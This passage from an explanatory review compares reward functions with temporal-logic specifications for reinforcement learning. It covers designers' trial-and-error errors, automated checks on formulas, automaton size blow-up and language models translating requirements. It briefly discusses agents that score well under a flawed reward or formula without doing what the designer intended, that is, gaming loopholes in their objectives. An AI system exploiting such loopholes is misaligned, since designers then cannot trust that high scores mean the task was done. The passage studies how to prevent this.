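Trial and error didn't reliably expose these faults, partly because it tests a reward and a learning algorithm together. Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and retrained agents with three standard algorithms on every reward they had tried. For 15 of the 22, an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. In a separate test,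 agents trained on the same reward spent about 139,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm, and about 15,000 with another. Good behaviour in a trial may therefore mean that the reward is good, or only that the algorithm hasn't learned the behaviour that scores highest under it.

Designing rewards by trial and error is also common outside the laboratory study. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. All eight author teams who described their design process had used trial and error. Only one of ten papers gave the full reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so readers could not check the other nine objectives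 from the papers alone.

### What a program can check

A formula is either true or false of a run, which gives a program more to work with than a set of reward values does:

| Check | Formula | Reward values |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A solver can determine whether any run satisfies the formula | No set of values contradicts itself |
| Sample runs | A program can list runs that the formula accepts and runs that it rejects | Every run gets a score, but no score marks the line between success and failure |
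| Two versions | A program can find a run that only one of them accepts | A program can compare how they rank policies, but the ranking depends on the environment |
| Finished policy | A model checker can compute the probability of success from a model of the environment | A program can compute the expected return, which may be high for an agent that fails |

Participants in the first capture-the-flag experiment had to work out for themselves whether any plan could satisfy a specification. A solver can determine this without human help. In the follow-up, a program checked 506 routes and rejected 108, so it caught many misunderstandings of individual runs even though accuracy didn't improve significantly.

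None of these checks can establish what the designer intended. The faulty petrol-station formula is consistent, and a model checker would confirm that a car with five visits satisfies it. Greenman and colleagues point out that if a system and its formula are wrong in the same way, the checker finds no counterexample. Sample runs are more useful here, but only if they include one that reveals the fault. A list of accepted runs might contain only cars that visit once, and the designer would then see nothing wrong.

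A program can choose better samples if it has two candidate formulas. For the correct and faulty petrol-station formulas, it could show a run with two visits, which only the faulty one accepts. The designer then only has to say whether that run is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method that learns formulas from such questions. The user labels runs and answers questions in plain language, and never has to read or write a formula. The researchers have not yet tested the method with human users or wrong labels, and it assumes a known limit on the size of the formula.

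People can also check rewards. In a small environment with known rules, a program can compute the best policy for a reward and show it to the designer, as Booth and colleagues did to assess their participants. They also point to a tool by He and Dragan that searches for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour, but warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Labels on runs can mislead in the same way, so both methods rely on people who can recognise a bad outcome when they see it.

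### When a short formula becomes a huge automaton

Many of these checks, and most methods of training from a formula, first convert the formula into an automaton. In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Suppose a robot scans one parcel per step, and each parcel has n yes-or-no properties, such as "fragile" or "heavy". At some point a customer makes a single request for one combination of properties. The run succeeds if the robot has already scanned a parcel with that combination. The LTL formula needs one clause per property to check that an earlier parcel matches the request, so its length grows in proportion to n.

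A deterministic automaton can't know in advance what the customer will request, so it has to keep track of every combination scanned so far. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and each may or may not have appeared:

| Properties | Possible combinations | Records the automaton must distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |

No deterministic automaton can avoid this. If two different records shared a state, the customer could request a combination that appears in only one of them, and the automaton would give the wrong answer for one of the two runs.

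Many useful formulas are far from this worst case. For example, "G not b and GF g" has a two-state automaton. But for formulas like the parcel example, a person can read the formula but not the automaton, which is what the training algorithm uses. Even the version with four properties would have more than 65 million states when its automaton is combined with 1,000 robot positions. An engineer who simplifies the automaton to make training possible has to check that the simpler version still means the same thing.

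### Having a language model write the formula

A designer could describe the task in plain language and ask a language model for the formula. The designer would then only have to read the formula, and in surveys by Greenman and colleagues, people made about half as many mistakes reading formulas as writing them. But the formula would look plausible, and people tend to approve specifications that are wrong. A model can also struggle with ambiguous English, as people do, since "the light will turn on" can mean that it is on at some point or that it changes from off to on.

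Human error rates don't show how often a language model would mistranslate a requirement. Agreement with a reference formula isn't enough to show that a translation is safe either, because someone has to write the reference, and experts also made mistakes when translating mathematical theorems. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, which might counter the tendency to approve whatever specification they are shown. A language model could supply the alternatives, and a program could find runs that satisfy some of them and violate others.

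### No direct comparison

In the best test of whether richer objectives reduce gaming, the same people would specify the same tasks both as rewards and in a richer formalism. Researchers would then train agents on each version and count how many scored well without doing what the designer wanted. A brief literature search found no such study, though one may exist.

Existing comparisons are narrower. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) reports two comparisons between rewards derived from logical formulas and heuristic rewards, on tasks that included a robot placing toast. In both, agents learned faster and reached better policies with the formula-based rewards. These results don't show how often different designers leave loopholes. Greenman and colleagues cite two studies that compare specification languages, but both are about logics, not rewards.

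The error rates from the human studies can't be compared directly, because the studies measured different things. For rewards, 53% of people failed to find values that worked in every layout, with an hour each and the ability to train agents. For LTL, 28% to 47% of answers to short exercises were wrong, and people wrote them without a tool to check their meaning. Nobody trained an agent on the faulty formulas, so it isn't known how many an agent would have exploited.
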